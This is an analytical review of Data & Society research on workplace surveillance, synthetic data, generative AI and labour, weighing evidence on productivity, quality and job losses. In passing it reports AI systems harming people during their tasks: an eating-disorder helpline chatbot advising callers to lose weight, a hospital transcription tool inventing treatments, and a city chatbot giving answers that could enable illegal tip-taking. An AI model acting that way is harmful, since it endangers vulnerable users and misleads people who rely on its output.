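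One of the techniques is synthetic data, which the UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* defines as artificial data that preserves the patterns and statistical properties of a real dataset. Patel, a law professor, says in UC Law San Francisco's *Do ‘Privacy-Preserving’ Technologies Harm Workers* (2025) that companies can use synthetic data to simulate and predict what workers will do.

Suppose a warehouse company wants to raise its quota. A software vendor trains a model on real records of scans, breaks, shifts and resignations, then uses it to generate records for thousands of workers who don't exist. Managers use these records to estimate how far they can raise the quota before too many people quit, then impose the new quota on the real workforce. They have learned how their workers are likely to react without looking at anyone's file, and a worker who asked to see her own data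 would find nothing in it to explain why her job had become harder.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) warn in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that releasing synthetic data, or the model that produced it, can still pose privacy risks to the people in the original records. But Longiaru and colleagues' main point would hold even if the technique were perfectly private, because the harm in the example comes from the quota.

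Other researchers have made similar arguments about AI in general. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, argue that privacy-preserving techniques have let companies extract more data and new kinds of data under cover of legal compliance. One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on separate devices or servers. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use federated learning and synthetic data to influence the law.

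It is less clear how urgent the problem is at work. Patel cites a forecast that the global market for privacy-enhancing technologies will grow from $2.4 billion in 2023 to $25.8 billion by 2033, but that covers every use of them, not just managing workers. The nine monitoring apps did something much cruder, sending real names and email addresses to outside companies, and for now this ordinary data sharing looks like the bigger problem.

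The brief differs in emphasis from *The Constant Boss*, in which Nguyen argued in 2021 that data protection could help workers stand up for themselves. Longiaru and colleagues say that protecting data does not necessarily protect workers, and propose addressing workers' lack of power directly, through new rights over workplace technology and better state enforcement of existing laws. Patel wants governments to focus less on each new technology and more on what she calls the "employer surveillance prerogative", and to give workers more say through unions and other organizations.

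This is a better answer to Rina's problem, although "say" is vague. IPPR's more specific proposals for Britain would require employers to consult workers before introducing surveillance technology and give unions a legal right to bargain over it. American unions have already bargained for some protections. Nguyen and Negrón mention that the Teamsters fought automated firings based only on monitoring data, and that the hospitality union UNITE HERE won privacy protections in its contracts.

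Longiaru and colleagues are right that privacy law is not enough, but their contrast between data and power can be overstated. The warehouse company's invented workers were based on real records, so a law that stopped the company from collecting every scan and bathroom break would have left the vendor with much less training data.

### What US law has adopted

Congress has not passed the protections Nguyen asked for. The labor advocate Sara Steffens testified to a House subcommittee in April, apparently of 2026, that no federal law requires employers to tell workers about AI monitoring, according to *When Does Workplace AI Cross the Line* by the newsletter writer brittannica.

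California has gone further. Its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses since January 2023, so they can ask to see, correct or delete much of the data their employers hold. Nguyen proposed a similar extension of consumer rights to workers in 2021. Limiting what employers do with the data has been harder. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire people.

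EPIC's July 2026 white paper, *Who's Got the Power*, urges states to limit how much data employers collect, ban or restrict harmful automated decision systems, and give workers the right to sue. The researchers who tested the nine apps want bans on selling or sharing worker data and on keeping it indefinitely, according to Northeastern University's page on the study. They also think regulators could act against some of the apps' practices under existing consumer protection and credit reporting laws.

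## Reports on generative AI and work

Nguyen's main publications on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, are two primers. Data & Society uses that name for short reports that frame a question and review evidence. The first, *Generative AI and Labor*, came out in December 2024. In it, Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) doubted two popular predictions: that AI would put masses of people out of work, and that it would free everyone for more meaningful tasks. They argued that AI's effects depend on how an industry is organized, who controls the software and whose work employers value.

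Nguyen and Mateescu begin their account of expertise with call centers. An experienced agent knows how to calm an angry customer but might struggle to explain how. They call this tacit knowledge, a term they take from a call center study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A model trained on transcripts can learn the agent's phrasing and suggest it to her colleagues without understanding why it works. The employer then has a copy of part of her skill and often gives her nothing in return.

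But a job also involves ethical norms, relationships and knowledge of how an institution works, which are harder to copy. In 2023, soon after helpline workers at the National Eating Disorders Association voted for a union, the organization dismissed them and replaced them with a chatbot. It had to suspend the chatbot because it was advising people who contacted the helpline to try losing weight.

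Pay can fall even when people still do much of the work. Copywriters now repair AI-generated text for less money than they used to get for similar work, because clients think the copywriters contribute less. One journalist in a survey compared AI to self-service checkout, since staff now do editing and proofreading that once went to freelancers. *Getting Beyond the AI Existential Crisis*, a January 2024 Data & Society post, also mentions self-checkout, describing cashiers left to run several registers at once. The post has no byline, but Nguyen almost certainly wrote it, because its author describes more than a decade in the labor movement and announces a series of talks that Data & Society credits Nguyen with curating.

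Overseeing a machine can pay well. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) points out that people who run complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace are well paid, while factory machine operators often earn less. This supports Nguyen and Mateescu's view that technology alone does not determine what the work is worth.

Nguyen and Mateescu's main example on accountability is Nevada, which hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeals and recommends whether to pay benefits. The state expected decisions to take minutes instead of hours. Critics replied that catching a biased recommendation requires a proper human review, which is hard to do in minutes. Employers have similar software that summarizes what their employees have done and drafts their performance evaluations. Nguyen and Mateescu treat this software as an extension of the algorithmic management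 that Nguyen had studied earlier.

Nguyen and Mateescu want unions and professional groups to set standards of professional ethics industry by industry. The union National Nurses United has published a bill of rights for nurses and patients. In their 2023 contract talks, Hollywood writers sought control over the use of generative AI, with full credit and pay, rather than a ban. Nguyen and Mateescu also want data rights to cover industrial data as well as personal information. *The "Privacy" Trap* made a similar argument ten months later.

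Many of the primer's examples are failures that made the news, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The primer also includes some measurements, such as a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The study tested 2024 software, so that figure is a poor guide to the tools a law firm can buy now.

### The second primer

Nguyen and her colleagues kept talking to workers after this. The talks she curated in 2024 had brought in call center workers, coders, therapists and performers. In May 2025, the program held a two-day online workshop for 50 researchers, designers, organizers and others. According to Data & Society's *What is Work Worth?*, the team had by then widened its scope from generative AI to AI in general.

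*Last Place in the AI-First Economy* followed in spring 2026 (its suggested citation is dated March and its web page April 1). Mateescu and colleagues based it largely on their 2025 interviews with experts. Experts who deal with workers in many industries can notice when the same practice turns up in several of them and explain how it works, but they can't establish how common it is. The researchers did not survey a sample of workers or measure pay, hours or output before and after employers brought in AI, so the primer can't show whether AI has left workers worse off on average. Mateescu and colleagues propose their four "trajectories" as a foundation for further research.

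They call the first trajectory "weaponized efficiency". Employers use the promise of efficiency to justify AI, while workers have no say in what counts as efficient. For example, health insurers use generative AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals use it to write appeals against the denials. Each side saves time and makes more work for the other. Some of this work is useful, because a patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay is better off if the hospital can appeal easily. But adding up the time saved in each office can overstate the gain to the health system.

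"Institutional capture" is about AI companies making themselves indispensable to schools, hospitals and government. A recent federal law requires more people on Medicaid to prove periodically that they work. Public employees therefore have millions of verifications to process, and state agencies are struggling to use AI to help. Mateescu and colleagues write that "policymaking often produces the problems that AI is then purported to solve". This is a good example of a government creating demand for AI, but it doesn't show capture by AI companies, since Congress wrote the rules.

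California State University has partnerships with Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia that, according to the researchers, steer whole educational programs. Faculty members complain that the decisions bypassed the university's normal process for choosing technology. A university that builds its courses around a supplier's tools will find it hard to stop using them.

In "occupational erosion", companies use AI to redefine expertise and pay less for it. Mateescu and colleagues give the example of Politico, where an arbitrator found that managers had violated the AI terms of the newsroom's union contract because the AI editorial tools did not meet journalistic standards. This example shows workers using their contract to resist erosion. However, a victory based on quality may not last, since a better tool could meet the standard. A clause that required managers to negotiate before introducing any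 tool would protect journalists for longer.

The last trajectory is racial and structural inequality. Mateescu and colleagues cite a report in which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found a "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have unions or similar organizations. They conclude that workers with the least power over AI are the most likely to be subjected to its worst uses.

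The mismatch doesn't fully support that claim. Exposure usually means that AI could do or speed up many of a job's tasks, which may hurt or help the worker. The mismatch alone also isn't evidence about race. The first primer has better evidence on that, from the researcher Molly Kinder. In Hollywood, women and people of color made up more than 80% of entry-level staff but only a third of executive producers. If studios automate assistants' jobs, they remove the first career step for many of the people who have only recently got into the industry.

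### Why employers want AI

According to Data & Society, Nguyen discussed in an April 2026 Guardian article why employers are pushing generative AI. Her fullest answer is in the primers. She and Mateescu advise asking what a tool allows an employer to do, apart from any gain in productivity. A tool may let a company replace staff with contractors, collect more data or justify cuts it already wanted to make. In a statement for Data & Society, Nguyen said that a better future requires changing "the structures of power, control, and ideology behind AI adoption in the workplace". The wording comes almost directly from the second primer, so the view is as much her co-authors' as hers.

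She has also argued that employers use the prospect of automation as a threat. In *AI Assistant or AI Boss?*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she and Mateescu discussed this and how AI devalues caregiving and other work traditionally done by women. Such a threat can be effective even if the technology performs poorly. In 2016, fast-food workers who wanted a $15 minimum wage heard that robots would replace them. McDonald's later tried chatbots at its drive-throughs but dropped them because they performed badly.

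An employer's motives for using AI can be hard to determine, as in nursing. Nvidia and the startup Hippocratic AI offered hospitals computer-generated nurses on video for $9 an hour, and said they were addressing a shortage. National Nurses United responded that the country has a surplus of licensed nurses, and that hospitals understaff their wards to save money and then lose nurses to the bad conditions. They could both be right, because a hospital can be short of nurses while plenty of licensed nurses don't want to work there. In that case, AI may fill a real gap and also spare the hospital from having to offer a better job.

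Employers can also push AI simply because they expect it to be useful, even if they haven't worked out how. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, blames vague orders from management for "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but has little substance. Employees have to use AI but don't know what for, so they produce something anyway. The researchers Nolan cites recommend clearer guidelines and more openness among staff about using AI. Those steps would not be enough to fix the problem Nguyen describes, since guidelines leave employers in control of the tools.

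### Productivity and quality

Mateescu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that efficiency gains from AI "remain to be proven and may vary widely across contexts". They saw only marginal or mixed results in coding, with less benefit for experienced programmers.

They had some evidence for this, including a July 2025 news report on a study by the research group METR. The study timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks and found that they took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, which suggests that people are not very good at judging how much time it saves them. That is also a reason for caution about another piece of the primer's evidence, surveys in which most employees who aren't managers said AI saved them little or no time.

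For coding, the word "marginal" is now out of date. METR tested tools from early 2025, and the best AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although a company still has to check the code and decide what to build.

The claim that gains were unproven was already too strong when the primer came out. Nguyen and Mateescu took the idea of tacit knowledge from a study that had found that an AI assistant helped call center agents resolve about 15% more issues per hour, with less experienced agents gaining the most.

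Even so, many companies have little to show for their spending on AI. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites figures from the consulting firm McKinsey showing that 88% of organizations use AI in some way, but 81% see no measurable effect on their bottom line. These figures are compatible with the call center result, since a tool can save an agent time without changing a large company's profits, especially if only a few departments use it.

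The primers support concerns about quality mainly with examples of individual failures. Nguyen and Mateescu describe a transcription tool used in hospitals that made up whole passages, including treatments that don't exist. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave false answers that could have led employers to take workers' tips illegally. These systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

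Two examples give some evidence of who bears the consequences when generative AI makes a mistake. When an airline's chatbot made a decision that conflicted with company policy, a judge held the airline to the chatbot's decision. But someone has to notice a mistake before a court can correct it, and a patient may never learn that software added an invented treatment to her records.

Poor AI output doesn't necessarily protect anyone's job, because an employer may accept mediocre work if it costs much less. The copywriters in the first primer lost income to AI text that was bad enough to need rewriting.

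### Job losses

Data & Society wants to move the debate beyond "assumptions of mass job displacement". In 2024 Nguyen and Mateescu wrote that the mass unemployment predicted in earlier waves of automation had not happened, and that automation changes jobs more often than it removes them. By 2026 Mateescu and colleagues were accusing Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart of using AI as an excuse for layoffs. They also had good reason to distrust some forecasts, since Democrats on a Senate committee had asked ChatGPT for the figure behind their claim that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs.

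The evidence so far partly supports them. Columbia SIPA concludes that AI is changing the tasks within jobs more than eliminating whole jobs. But it cites a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee that links greater exposure to AI with lower employment, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. Both findings can be true, because an occupation can survive while employers hire fewer young people into it. The second finding agrees with the primers' warning about entry-level jobs.

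Radiologists, by contrast, are busier and better paid than ever, according to Brookings, even though AI can already outperform doctors in radiology. Brookings notes that liability and regulation slow AI adoption in medicine. Radiologists also have professional standing that call center workers lack, which Nguyen and Mateescu would expect to matter.

As Brookings also warns, findings from current data are only weak evidence about the future, including the next few years. Nguyen and Mateescu were right that earlier predictions of mass unemployment had failed, but that is a poor reason to expect such predictions to fail for much more capable systems.

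### What holds if AI works well

Some of the primers' claims depend on AI working badly. If a chatbot gave consistently good advice, nobody would have to repair its work for low pay. It would also be harder to argue that AI can't replace expertise, and layoffs that companies attribute to AI would look less like an excuse. Unions that object to a tool mainly because it makes mistakes will have a weaker case each time the supplier improves it.

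The claims about ownership and control would still apply if the AI tools worked well. The call center assistant helped new agents by spreading the habits of good ones. The better it works, the more the good agents' knowledge is worth to the employer, and the stronger their claim to be paid for it. Accurate software for evaluating staff could still leave a worker with no way to appeal. A studio with excellent AI assistants would hire fewer human assistants, which would worsen the loss of entry-level jobs. Dependence on a few suppliers would probably grow too.

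Mateescu and colleagues are least convincing on what to do if the gains are real. They mention proposals to share the gains with workers, but object that these take the gains for granted. That objection no longer holds in call centers and software, where it has become more urgent to decide who gets the money. The primers also contain little about severance or income support. A right to negotiate over how an employer uses AI helps people who keep their jobs, but it does little for a call center agent who has already lost hers.

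### AI safety

Nguyen does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk, such as the danger that AI escapes human control. In its January 2024 post on generative AI and labor, Data & Society complains of "excessive focus on long-term existential questions" and lists unpaid use of writers' work, scripted call center jobs and edited photographs of models as neglected problems. The post does not judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
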